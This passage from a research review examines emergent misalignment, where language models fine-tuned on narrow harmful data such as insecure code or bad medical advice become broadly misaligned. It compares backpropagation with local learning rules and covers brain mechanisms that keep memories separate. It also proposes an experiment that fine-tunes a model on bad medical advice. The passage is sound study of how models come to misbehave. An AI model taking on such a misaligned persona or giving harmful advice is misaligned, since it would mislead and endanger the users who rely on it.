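| General | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Narrow | 0.158 | 0.526 | −0.474 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |

The narrow solution needs a weight change more than twice as large as the general solution does, because the medicine weight must cancel the author weight's effect. Gradient descent on the code question alone ends at the general solution, since every step is a multiple of (3, 1, 0). Training reaches the narrow solution only if it also includes the medical question with a target of 0, which has the same role as the KL penalty.

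Hebb's rule also moves the weights along (3, 1, 0). In its simplest form, the rule could not learn the narrow solution even with the medical question included, because a target output of 0 produces no weight change.

The toy network does not explain the lower loss, because both solutions fit the code question perfectly. One possible reason is that a narrow model must recognise which questions are medical, and the standard training loss penalises rare failures heavily. Suppose a narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 90% on nine questions out of ten, but only 0.1% on the tenth, which it fails to recognise as medical. Its average loss is 0.79, compared with 0.51 for a general model that gives the training answer a probability of 60% every time. This explanation is a conjecture, and modern language models should rarely fail to recognise a medical question.

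#### The part played by optimisation

Because there are two solutions, optimisation matters in a way that the inference account can obscure. Pretraining may make the general solution available, but fine-tuning determines which solution the model reaches. Adapters and full fine-tuning on insecure code started from the same pretrained model and gave different results, which suggests the same.

An intervention during training can also increase the misalignment it was meant to reduce. Nadaf cites a result from Drake and Eberstadt, who pushed a model's activity away from the persona direction during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it. They attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the push. They used a model with 7 billion weights and trained it only once for each condition.

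Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a less misaligned solution by changing only the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with schedules that lowered the step size smoothly, restarted it or moved it up and down in cycles. They then looked for any run that was better aligned than another despite having a lower training loss.

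With at least 200 test questions, the largest advantage was between about 1.5 and 4 points on a 100-point scale. Runs with lower training loss generally showed more misalignment. The schedules did not lead to a narrow solution, which suggests that the general one is easy to reach under ordinary fine-tuning. But every run followed the gradient, so these results are little evidence about a rule with a different teaching signal.

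### Distance from the training data

The strongest case against a general evil persona comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, in which Li, Dai and colleagues predict where misalignment will appear. They took 822 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning on harmful data, they measured how far each prompt was from that data inside the model:

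distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The cosine similarity is the dot product of two activity patterns after scaling each to length 1. One pattern came from the test prompt, and the other was the average pattern across the training prompts.

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. This correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Without the harmful fine-tuning, the average was −0.07.

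Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance would predict a single answer. For the three datasets of bad advice, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness could explain part of the pattern. Li and colleagues did not find this problem with insecure code.

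The kernel formula gives a similar prediction for many local rules as well as for backpropagation. Li and colleagues' result therefore supports an explanation based on shared representations, but it does not show that backpropagation causes the spread.

#### Same content, different format

Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data but kept its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and insecure code into answers to requests for advice. The advice format produced more misalignment than the code format, and changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

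A pure inference account does not obviously predict such a large drop, because bad medical advice is still bad when it appears in code. But the code format may weaken the evidence about the author, since a function that returns bad advice could have an innocent purpose, such as testing a filter.

#### Directions that fail to transfer

Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed very similar misalignment directions. Such a direction is the difference between a model's average activity for misaligned and aligned answers. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for datasets with similar formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04.

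The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it increased the rate to 15.3%.

This limits what we can conclude from Nadaf's finding that three separately fine-tuned models had shifted their activity in nearly the same direction. All three were trained on advice, one each about medicine, finance and sport. But the two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a subspace contains many directions, some perpendicular. Training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice could shift a model's activity in different directions within the same persona subspace.

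Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. On unfiltered Chatbot Arena prompts, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil instructions. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning differs from adopting an evil persona. But the −0.08 average combines −0.66 in Olmo with +0.69 in Gemma, so it does not show that distance is irrelevant in models instructed to be evil.

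#### Overlap in activity and gradients

Other measurements support the link with overlap. Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of each test prompt's activity lay within the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activity. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely the shift in a test prompt's activity after fine-tuning matched the shifts for the training prompts. Overlap with random directions explained about 3%. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%.

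Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared gradients instead. They took two models already misaligned by training on insecure code and collected harmful answers to questions that were not about code. They then measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples matched those of the harmful answers.

A randomly chosen example of insecure code matched unrelated harmful answers better than a randomly chosen example of secure code did 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% expected by chance. Insecure code and the harmful answers therefore tend to push the weights in similar directions.

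This fits the accumulation account, but it fits the inference account just as well, because a shared persona variable would also make the gradients similar. These figures also come from models that were already misaligned, so they do not show that the similarity caused the misalignment.

### The two roles of the learning rule

In a language model, the learning rule affects how far a lesson spreads in two ways, mostly at different stages of training. Pretraining builds the representations that connect different subjects, and fine-tuning applies the new lesson to those representations. Both stages use backpropagation, so it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other.

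Nadaf found a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning, but the model had already gone through both pretraining and further training as an assistant, and either could have created the subspace. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give a clearer answer for another model, OLMo-3-7B. They extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from 17 versions of the model saved during pretraining.

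Usable persona directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activity still made it express the corresponding traits. Later training changed the directions considerably (the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions), but it was refining existing persona representations rather than creating new ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in a second model, Apertus-8B.

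Backpropagation built these directions, but other learning rules might build them too. Nadaf suggests that a model represents authors because their traits are correlated across subjects. For example, someone reckless about money may also be reckless about medicine. A variable for the author would then help the model predict text under any learning rule. A local rule good enough to learn language might build a similar variable, or it might keep subjects more separate.

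Examples in a prompt help isolate the effect of existing representations, because they influence a model without changing any weights. Vetter and colleagues cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow harmful examples in a prompt led to broad misalignment. A narrow lesson can therefore spread without backpropagation during the lesson. Backpropagation may still make the spread larger or change its form. When Li and colleagues put eight harmful examples in a prompt, the resulting misbehaviour did not vary with distance in the same way as misbehaviour from fine-tuning.

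Soligo, Turner and colleagues' narrow model started from the same pretrained representations as the broadly misaligned model, but an additional penalty during fine-tuning kept the lesson within medicine. Shared representations therefore make broad misalignment easy to learn but not inevitable. The penalty changed the objective and supplied examples from other subjects, while the learning rule was still backpropagation.

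Evolution strategies come closer to changing only the fine-tuning rule. However, the studies of them measured ordinary abilities rather than misalignment, and the method is not local.

Researchers would need to vary the learning rule independently in pretraining and fine-tuning to fully separate their effects. If a lesson spread equally far in the same pretrained model whether it was fine-tuned with backpropagation or a local rule, the fine-tuning rule would not explain the lesson's breadth. If the lesson spread less in a model pretrained with a local rule, even when fine-tuned with backpropagation, the difference would lie in the representations. None of these language-model studies includes a model pretrained with a local rule.

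## Training the same small network with backpropagation and with local rules

Researchers have compared backpropagation with local rules directly, though in networks much smaller than a language model. Such a comparison isolates the learning rule only if the two networks have the same architecture and starting weights, since both affect which inputs have overlapping representations. The networks should also perform equally well on the new task before researchers test them on the old ones, so that neither rule looks better just because it learned less.

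The learning rate is the one setting that should differ between rules. The same rate can produce large steps under one rule and small steps under another, so researchers need to tune it separately for each. The best rate also depends on the goal, because the rate that gives the fastest learning on a new task may cause more forgetting than a rate chosen to do well on both the old and new tasks.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) met most of these conditions in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. They compared backpropagation with a method they call prospective configuration. Backpropagation changes the weights first, which changes the network's activity the next time it receives the input. Prospective configuration first moves the activity towards a pattern that fits the correct output, then changes the weights to reinforce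 that pattern.

### Settling before learning

Song and colleagues' main simulations use predictive coding networks, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next. The prediction error of layer l is its actual activity minus the predicted activity:

εₗ = xₗ − Wₗ₋₁ f(xₗ₋₁)

Here x is activity, W is a matrix of weights and f is the activation function. The network's energy, E, is half the sum of all the squared errors. Training on one example has three steps:

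1. Fix the input units at the input and the output units at the target.
2. Let the hidden activity settle by repeatedly changing it in the direction that lowers the energy: Δxₗ = γ [ −εₗ + f′(xₗ) ∘ (Wₗᵀ εₗ₊₁) ]
3. Change the weights to lower the energy further: ΔWₗ = α εₗ₊₁ f(xₗ)ᵀ

In the second step, γ is the step size, f′ is the slope of the activation function and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term pulls a unit towards the activity that the previous layer predicts for it, and the second pulls it towards a value that would reduce the errors in the next layer. In the third step, each weight changes by the learning rate α times the error at the receiving unit times the output of the sending unit. Both formulas use only signals from a unit and its neighbours, so the rule is local. It needs backward connections as strong as the forward ones, but Song and colleagues point out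 that connections that start equal stay equal, because the rule changes both by the same amount.

Predictive coding networks allow a fair comparison because, when their output units are not fixed to a target, they give the same output as an ordinary network with the same weights. Both learning rules can therefore start from exactly the same behaviour. The main drawback is time, because in most of the simulations the activity took around 60 steps to settle before each weight change.

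If the network's activity settles for only the first few steps, the weight changes can be equivalent to those of backpropagation, but they become different as settling continues. The same local circuit can therefore carry out either method, so any difference in how far the two methods spread a lesson comes from the settling, not from locality itself.

### The bear at the river

Song and colleagues use the example of a bear to explain the difference. The bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but does not hear the water, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of the sound without changing its expectation of the smell.

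Their network for this example has one input unit for the sight of the river, one hidden unit, and two output units for the sound and the smell. All the weights start at 1, so both outputs are 1. The targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell, and the learning rate is 0.2. The figures below assume linear units.

The error at the sound output is −1, so backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden unit to the sound output from 1 to 0.8, and the weight from the sight input to the hidden unit by the same amount. The sound output falls to 0.64. But the smell output also depends on the weight from the sight input to the hidden unit, so it falls to 0.8 even though it was already correct.

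Under prospective configuration, the hidden activity h first settles at the value with the lowest energy:

E = ½ [ (h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)² ]

The minimum is at h = 2/3, where the hidden unit predicts too little smell, leaving an error of +1/3 at the smell output. The weight to the smell output rises to 1.044, which offsets most of the fall in the weight from the sight to the hidden unit. The sound output falls to 0.850, but the smell output falls only to 0.975.

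Prospective configuration also changed the sound output less than backpropagation did, so the table includes a backpropagation run with a smaller learning rate that lowers the sound output by the same amount as prospective configuration. Spread is the fall in the smell output divided by the fall in the sound output.

| Rule | Sound after one update | Smell after one update | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
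| Backpropagation, rate 0.2 | 0.640 | 0.800 | 0.56 |
| Backpropagation, rate 0.078 | 0.850 | 0.922 | 0.52 |
| Prospective configuration, bear smells salmon | 0.850 | 0.975 | 0.17 |
| Prospective configuration, bear's nose is blocked | 0.855 | 0.900 | 0.69 |

The last row changes the example so that the bear's nose is blocked and the bear learns nothing about the smell that day. The smell output therefore has no target, and the network leaves it free, as Song and colleagues do with untrained outputs in their reinforcement learning simulations. The hidden unit now settles at 0.5, and the smell output's weight doesn't rise because that output has no error. The spread is 0.69, greater than under backpropagation.

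So in this network, prospective configuration protects the smell only when the training example includes it. Narrow fine-tuning is more like the blocked-nose case. A dataset of bad medical advice contains no targets for questions about finance, so it produces no errors that could keep the network's answers to those questions the same.

#### Target alignment

Song and colleagues measure this kind of interference with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the direction in which learning moves the output and the direction from the original output to the target. A value of 1 means the output moved straight towards the target. In the original bear example with a rate of 0.2, target alignment is 0.87 under backpropagation and 0.99 under prospective configuration.

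A network with no hidden layer always has a target alignment of 1. In random linear networks with up to 25 layers of weights, Song and colleagues found that alignment fell with depth under backpropagation but stayed much higher under prospective configuration. A 15-layer network also learned image classification faster under prospective configuration.

Target alignment compares different outputs for the same input, whereas emergent misalignment involves different inputs. Song and colleagues similarly say that prospective configuration reduces interference while a network learns a single association, and that the brain probably has other mechanisms for reducing interference between associations.

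### Alternating tasks and changing labels

Two of Song and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring spread between tasks. Both use FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories, and a network with 32 units in each hidden layer.

In one experiment, Song and colleagues trained the network alternately on two tasks, classifying five randomly chosen categories and classifying the other five. Both tasks used the same five output units, so a unit that stood for trousers in one task could stand for a shoe in the other. Training switched tasks every four weight updates, for 84 updates in total. They tested the network on both tasks after every update and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. With prospective configuration, the network forgot less of the task it was not training on than with backpropagation, and it relearned each task better when training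 returned to it.

The other experiment tested concept drift, in which the correct answers change over time. Both rules started from the same network, already trained with backpropagation. Every 64 passes through the data, Song and colleagues shuffled the meanings of five of the ten output units, making about 46 changes over 3,000 passes. The network had to learn the new labels without losing the five that had stayed the same. Prospective configuration had a much lower average error than backpropagation, and they describe the gap in this task as particularly large.

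The main text shows both results as graphs without stating the error rates, so it gives no exact size for the advantage. A fair comparison would also need to measure forgetting at equal performance on the new task, which Song and colleagues did not do. They chose the best learning rate for each rule by its average error over all of training, which combines how quickly a network learns with how much it forgets.

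The drift experiment is more relevant to language models because it changed the rule only after backpropagation had built the representations. But the network kept training on all ten categories, including the five whose labels had not changed. Like the bear that could smell the salmon, it therefore had targets for what it was supposed to keep.

### Learning about a context that was not shown

The same settling process can make a lesson spread further than backpropagation does. Song and colleagues show this with an earlier experiment in which 24 people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. During training, the force pushed in the positive direction when the background was blue and in the negative direction when it was red, and people learned to compensate for both.

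After a period without any push, the participants had test trials with each combination of colour and push. Before and after each test trial, they made a movement against a blue background, which showed how much the trial had changed their compensation for blue. A red trial with the positive push, which had been paired with blue, changed their compensation for blue more than a blue trial with the negative push did. A red trial should not have affected blue if people linked the push only to the colour they saw.

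Song and colleagues modelled this with two input units for the colours, two hidden units for the contexts and two output units for the directions of the push. Prospective configuration reproduced the pattern in people's behaviour, and backpropagation did not. They fitted the learning rates and the spread of starting weights to the data separately for each rule, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain backpropagation's failure. Larger networks with more connections gave the same result.

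A simplified version of the network shows why. Suppose that after training, the weight from each colour to its own hidden unit is 1, as are the weights from the blue hidden unit to the positive push and from the red hidden unit to the negative push. All other weights are 0. The network now receives a red background with a positive push.

- Under backpropagation, the blue unit has an activity of 0 because the background is not blue. The weights leading from it do not change, and neither does the compensation for blue.
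- Under prospective configuration, the positive push is fixed at the output, and the existing connection pulls the blue unit up to an activity of 0.5. The weights leading from it can now change, which strengthens the compensation for blue.

For a small learning rate α, prospective configuration changes the compensation for red by α and the compensation for blue by 0.5α, so the spread from red to blue is 0.5. Backpropagation changes the compensation for red by 3α and does not change the compensation for blue, so the spread is 0.

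A second human experiment gives a similar result. People chose between two options, one of which was more likely to pay out. When they lost money on one option and then switched, a signal of expected reward in the medial prefrontal cortex rose, as if the loss had taught them that the other option was better. Prospective configuration reproduced this rise in a small network with a hidden unit that represented which option was better, but backpropagation did not.

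The experiments do not establish that the brain uses prospective configuration. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* uses a more abstract model to explain several other findings about how people adapt their movements. In this model, a person continually estimates the current context from all available information. Such a model does not depend on prospective configuration's rule for changing synapses. But the experiments do count against the idea that what people learn always stays in the context where they learned it.

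In prospective configuration, the outcome changes hidden activity before any weights change, which has opposite effects on spread in the bear example and the motor task. With the bear, it reveals an error that protects the smell. In the motor task, it activates a context that is absent from the input. A narrow harmful lesson could spread in the second way. If a network had a hidden unit for careless authors, with strong connections to harmful answers, a harmful target could activate that unit even when the question did not, and the weights leading from it would then change. If this conjecture is right, a local rule could strengthen a persona that backpropagation would leave alone.

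### Less forgetting in a different architecture

The largest reported advantage for local learning comes from *The Art of Not Forgetting*, which appeared in two versions in July 2026. Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula (2026) propose in the first version that forgetting is a structural consequence of how backpropagation assigns credit. Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026) say in the revised version that they are not trying to show that backpropagation alone causes forgetting.

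The Cognitive Memory Primitive (CMP) predicts the next byte of a text. It combines each pair of bytes into a sparse code using fixed random numbers, keeping only the 64 largest of 1,024 values. A memory stores these codes and retrieves similar ones. Finally, a single layer of weights, trained with the delta rule, turns the codes and retrieved memories into a prediction.

The researchers trained CMP on one kind of text after another, including Wikipedia, Python code and Shakespeare, without returning to earlier texts. They compared it with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that had about the same number of parameters (6.5 million) and was trained on the same amount of data. They measured forgetting as the average rise in bits per byte on earlier texts. More bits per byte means worse prediction.

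| System | Rise in bits per byte on earlier texts |
|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 2.79 |
| Transformer, with protection for important weights | 2.25 |
| CMP | 0.15 |

CMP forgot about 19 times less than the ordinary transformer and 15 times less than the transformer protected by online elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

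This comparison holds the number of parameters and the data fixed, but little else. The transformer learns its internal representations, while CMP's basic codes never change. CMP also has sparse codes and a separate memory, which can each reduce interference under any learning rule.

CMP has its own protection for old weights as well. After each kind of text, it adds up how far each weight matrix has moved on average, and it then divides later changes to that matrix by

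1 + 5 × (total average movement so far)

For example, if a matrix has moved by an average of 0.2 in total, its later updates are half as large. Atmuri and colleagues acknowledge in their first version that a plain delta rule would overwrite weights needed for earlier texts. Neither version reports a result on text without this protection, so readers cannot tell how much the local rule contributed.

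A more basic problem with attributing the result to the learning rule is that the delta rule and backpropagation make the same changes to a single layer of weights, and with fixed codes only one layer lies between the activity and the error. CMP differs in that it does not adjust the earlier stages to reduce the final error. A better comparison would be a transformer with all but its last layer frozen, which could still learn by backpropagation.

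CMP also had less to forget. It scored about 3.1 to 3.3 bits per byte, which is much worse than a well-trained transformer but better than a simple table of which byte usually follows which. A fair measure of spread would divide the forgetting by how much each system had learned from the new text.

The order of the texts also affected CMP's forgetting, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 across three orders in a test with five kinds of text and less training data. The figure for the original order, 0.2353, is identical to that from a separate run with all 15 kinds of text, so it is unclear how many kinds of text some of the results cover.

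On Split-MNIST, where a network learns handwritten digits two at a time, the protected sparse version of CMP did no better than a dense version. Both versions improved very slightly on earlier digits, so there was no forgetting for the protection to prevent.

### Other networks without full backpropagation

A much simpler network trained with a local rule did forget. In *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics*, Li and Choa (2026) trained a network with ten units in each layer to link one input to two outputs (pair A), and then a different input to two other outputs (pair B). The network had two forward layers and two feedback layers for reconstructing earlier activity. Its learning rule combined a Hebbian term, a term that limits weight growth, and an error term where a target was available.

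Li and Choa divided the change in average connection strength during training on B by the change during training on A. For the two outputs in pair A, the ratios were −1.27 and −1.05, so learning B removed everything that training on A had added, and slightly more. In the feedback layer, the ratios were 0.04 and 0.05, so those connections hardly changed during training on B. The network therefore kept a trace of pair A in the feedback layer, but not in the connections that produced its answers.

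This loss occurred even though the two pairs shared no active input or output units. One reason is that training on B also set a target of 0 for the outputs in pair A. When Li and Choa removed the error term from the rule, the network no longer suppressed the old pair effectively, but it also could not retain both pairs when training alternated between them, as it could with the full rule. The study did not include a version trained with backpropagation, so it does not show which method would have forgotten more.

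*Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) reports that predictive coding, a local rule, retained earlier tasks 15.3% better on average than backpropagation. But both systems used replay, in which a network generates examples like those from earlier tasks and trains on them. The advantage could come from better replayed examples rather than from a rule that interferes less with earlier learning.

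Researchers could now test forgetting in larger networks that learn locally. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) introduces predictive coding networks that learn from natural video. The team trained the same architecture in several ways. One version used backpropagation throughout. Another gave each level its own objective but let gradients flow between levels, and a third blocked that flow.

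Comparing the last two isolates the effect of sending errors between levels. The blocked version still learned representations that matched human brain activity at least as well as two standard vision models did, and it came fairly close to those models at recognising actions in video. It was only partly local, because each level still used gradients internally. Gütlin and colleagues suggest that local learning might make networks more resistant to forgetting, but say this still needs to be investigated.

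### An experiment with a language model

No one appears to have published a test of emergent misalignment in a language model fine-tuned with a local rule. The closest template for such an experiment comes from image recognition. In *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*, Cardoni and Leroux (2025) trained networks on ordinary images with backpropagation, then fine-tuned them on altered images with either backpropagation or predictive coding.

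The five-layer network reached 87.7% accuracy on small colour photographs turned upside down after fine-tuning with predictive coding, and 87.2% after fine-tuning with backpropagation. It started from the same representations under both rules and learned the new task almost equally well, as a fair comparison requires. But the main results do not include accuracy on the original upright photographs after fine-tuning, which would have shown how much each rule disturbed what the network had already learned.

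A language-model version could use bad medical advice as the narrow lesson. It would need the following parts:

1. Start every run from the same pretrained model, with the same trainable weights and the same training examples.
2. Fine-tune some copies with backpropagation and others with predictive coding, tuning the learning rate separately. Varying how long the activity settles would give a series of rules between the two.
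3. Save each model at several points, and compare models that give bad answers to the same share of new medical questions, such as 20%, 40% and 60%.
4. At each level, measure misaligned answers to questions on other subjects, including some worded like the training data.
5. Repeat everything with good medical advice, using several random seeds.

In the third step, suppose both models give bad answers to 60% of medical questions, up from near zero. If the backpropagation model gives misaligned answers to 40% of general questions, as in Soligo, Turner and colleagues' experiment, its spread is 40/60, or 0.67. If the predictive coding model gives misaligned answers to 10%, its spread is 0.17, which would be good evidence that the fine-tuning rule matters. Similar spreads would suggest that the rule makes little difference.

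The researchers would also have to check the answers' length. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that models seemed to recover quickly from emergent misalignment when fine-tuned on good data, but that most of this effect disappeared after controlling for response length. Two learning rules could easily produce answers of different lengths, and a judge might mistake that for a difference in alignment.

The main practical obstacle is depth. Cardoni and Leroux found that predictive coding did worse as their networks got deeper, even though their deepest network was tiny compared with a language model. One way to shorten the path that errors have to travel is to freeze most of the model and train low-rank adapters in the last few layers. The backpropagation run would then need the same restriction, because the choice of trainable weights can itself change how far a lesson spreads.

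## How the brain limits where a lesson is stored

A learning rule determines how a synapse changes, but other mechanisms help determine which synapses can change. Most of the small networks above had no such mechanisms. The brain has several, and they could keep a lesson narrow whatever learning rule the brain uses.

### Sparse allocation to excitable neurons

An experience leaves lasting changes in only some of the neurons in a brain region. Neuroscientists call these changes an engram, and reactivating the changed cells brings back the memory.

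*Continuing the search for the engram* (Josselyn, 2010) describes how Josselyn's team influenced which cells join an engram in the lateral amygdala, a region mice need for learning to fear a sound. The team used a virus to raise the level of CREB, a protein that makes neurons more excitable, in roughly 15% of the neurons there. The mice then heard a tone followed by a mild foot shock. Neurons with extra CREB were three times as likely as their neighbours to be active after training or testing, while neurons with a disabled form of CREB were one-twelfth as likely.

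In mice trained to fear a tone, killing the neurons with extra CREB after training disrupted that fear, as if it had erased the memory. The mice could still learn a new fear, and killing a similar number of other neurons did not disrupt the old one. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020), which describes these results, also reports that an engram in a given region stays about the same size however strong the memory is. A stronger memory uses more synapses between engram cells, and inhibitory neurons help to limit how many cells take part.

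In the amygdala, the cells that store one memory stay more excitable for several hours, so they are likely to also store a memory formed during that time. Small engrams can therefore overlap more than the earlier k/N calculation predicted, because it assumed a fresh random choice of cells for each lesson. Two fear memories formed between 30 minutes and 6 hours apart shared neurons, but memories formed 24 hours apart did not. When researchers extinguished one of two linked fears by repeating its cue without the shock, the other fear faded as well. The link formed even when one cue was a light and the other a tone.

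Because more excitable neurons are more likely to store a lesson, the brain separates lessons mainly by when they are learned, not by subject. Two unrelated lessons learned on the same afternoon could share more neurons than two related lessons learned a week apart. In another experiment, researchers made a random group of neurons in the smell cortex more excitable, and those neurons became part of the memory of either a reward or a punishment, depending on which came next.

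Excitability doesn't fully explain where a lesson is stored. *Excitability-Independent Memory Allocation for Repeated Event* cites evidence that when mice repeated the same fear training 24 hours later, the set of engram cells in the amygdala changed and the original cells were no longer needed. A repeated lesson may therefore not stay in the small group of cells that first stored it, which matters for the comparison with fine-tuning, where a lesson is also repeated many times.

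### Plasticity on single dendritic branches

Two lessons can use the same neuron without changing the same synapses. Individual branches of a neuron's dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, which let in calcium and trigger changes in nearby synapses. *Branch-specific dendritic Ca(2+) spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity* (Cichon and Gan, 2015) found that different movement tasks produced these spikes on different branches of the same neurons in mice. According to a press release on Technology Networks, running forwards and running backwards produced completely separate patterns. The patterns depended on a particular type of cell, and when the researchers switched those cells off, the mice lost what they had just learned.

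Chemistry and anatomy both help keep changes local. *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making* notes that when a single dendritic spine (the small bump that carries a synapse) is active, some of the signalling molecules involved in plasticity spread only about 5 to 10 micrometres along the dendrite. When a neuron fires, it also sends a pulse back into its dendrites. *Dendritic branch structure compartmentalizes voltage-dependent calcium influx* reports that in some branches this pulse fails to open the calcium channels it opens in neighbouring branches, although it can still boost the calcium that enters through active synapses.

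But changes on the same branch can also link lessons. Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, imaged neurons while mice explored unfamiliar surroundings. The same stretches of dendrite were more likely to be active in two contexts if the visits were 5 hours apart than if they were 7 days apart. New spines followed the same pattern:

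| Interval | New spines clustered with spines from the earlier session | Average distance to the nearest one |
|---|---|---|
| Two new contexts, 5 hours apart | 43.3% | 7.7 micrometres |
| Two new contexts, 7 days apart | 19.6% | 17 micrometres |
| Home cage, 5 hours or 7 days apart | about 32% | 10.7 micrometres |

The home-cage figures show that clustering is common even without a new experience, so the increase at 5 hours is moderate.

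Another experiment tested whether shared dendrites cause memories to link. Mice do not normally link two contexts they explore two days apart. Sehgal and colleagues tagged the dendrites that were active in the first context and stimulated them with light the next day. A day later, the mice received a shock in a second context. When tested later, they also froze more in the first context, where they had not been shocked, than in a new one. In recorded cells, the light caused only small voltage changes and no firing, so the effect probably came from the dendrites.

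### Chemical signals that open and close plasticity

Neuromodulators such as dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine can control when synapses change. In Yagishita and colleagues' experiment, dopamine had this effect only if it arrived within a brief window after a synapse was active. This timing limits a lesson to recently active synapses, whatever the lesson is about.

In 1998, Michael Kilgard and Michael Merzenich showed how powerful such a signal can be. They played a tone to rats while electrically stimulating the nucleus basalis, which sends acetylcholine to much of the cortex. After several hundred pairings a day for about three weeks, a much larger part of the auditory cortex responded to the tone's frequency. The stimulation carried no information about the tone, so the sound itself must have determined which connections changed. Acetylcholine can also act on dendrites. It prolongs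 their calcium spikes in slices of hippocampus, according to *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*.

By itself, a broadcast signal does little to confine a lesson, as in the example of the baby and the bottle, but other restrictions can narrow its effect. Suppose a signal reaches a million synapses, 2% of them carry a recent trace, and only one branch in ten is open to change. If these restrictions are independent, 2,000 synapses change.

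### Pattern separation in the hippocampus

All these mechanisms work better if similar experiences activate different cells. Pattern separation turns similar inputs into less similar patterns of activity, and researchers attribute much of it to the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus.

Suppose, for example, that two rooms each activate four input cells and share three of them, so the overlap is 75%. The next layer has one cell for every possible trio of input cells, and each cell fires only when all three of its inputs are active. Each room activates four of these cells, but only one cell responds to both rooms, so the overlap falls to 25% without any learning. Training the second layer's output connections would therefore spread a lesson less than training the first layer's, under either Hebb's rule or the delta rule.

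Josselyn and Tonegawa describe an experiment on how the dentate gyrus keeps fear memories precise. One day after a shock, mice froze only where they had received it. Sixteen days after it, they also froze in a place where they had never been shocked. At the earlier test, the dentate engram cells had strong connections to inhibitory cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus. When the researchers genetically strengthened this inhibitory circuit, without replacing the learning rule, the memory stayed precise even at the later test.

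The dentate gyrus may also limit which lessons an animal uses in a given context. In *Dentate gyrus ensembles gate context-dependent neural states and memory retrieval*, Coelho, Mocle and colleagues (2024) trained mice to associate smells with particular contexts and manipulated dentate activity to study which association the mice retrieved. A lesson can seem narrow because it is stored separately or because the animal doesn't retrieve it in the current context, and a behavioural test in one context can't distinguish between the two.

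### Fast hippocampal and slow cortical learning

Keeping every experience separate would make it hard to learn what experiences have in common. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain handles this conflict with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores individual events quickly in patterns that overlap little. The neocortex learns slowly, using overlapping patterns that capture general structure. The hippocampus can then replay recent events, mixing them with other experience, so the neocortex learns from them gradually.

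In one simulation, a network that had learned facts about plants and animals then had to learn about penguins, which are birds that swim but cannot fly. When it trained only on the penguin facts, it learned them quickly but lost much of what it knew about other animals. When the penguin facts were mixed in with the old ones, it learned them more slowly and lost far less. Both versions used backpropagation, so the difference came from the order of the examples.

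Narrow fine-tuning resembles the first version, but mixing in other examples doesn't fully solve the problem. When Soligo, Turner and colleagues added enough of them to stop the spread, their model also largely failed to learn the narrow lesson.

Evidence from engrams fits the idea of a gradual transfer to the cortex. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a study that labelled cells in the prefrontal cortex of mice during fear training. Returning the mice to the same place reactivated these cells 13 days later but not 2 days later, while engram cells in the dentate gyrus were reactivated at 2 days but not at 13. Early on, stimulating the prefrontal cells with light could already bring back the fear, even though the cells did not respond to the natural cue. Blocking input from the dentate engram cells after training stopped the prefrontal cells from maturing.

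This transfer can turn a detailed memory into a more general one. On this view, the hippocampus keeps a lesson separate at first, but the cortex may later combine it with other knowledge.

#### Replay can spread fear backwards in time

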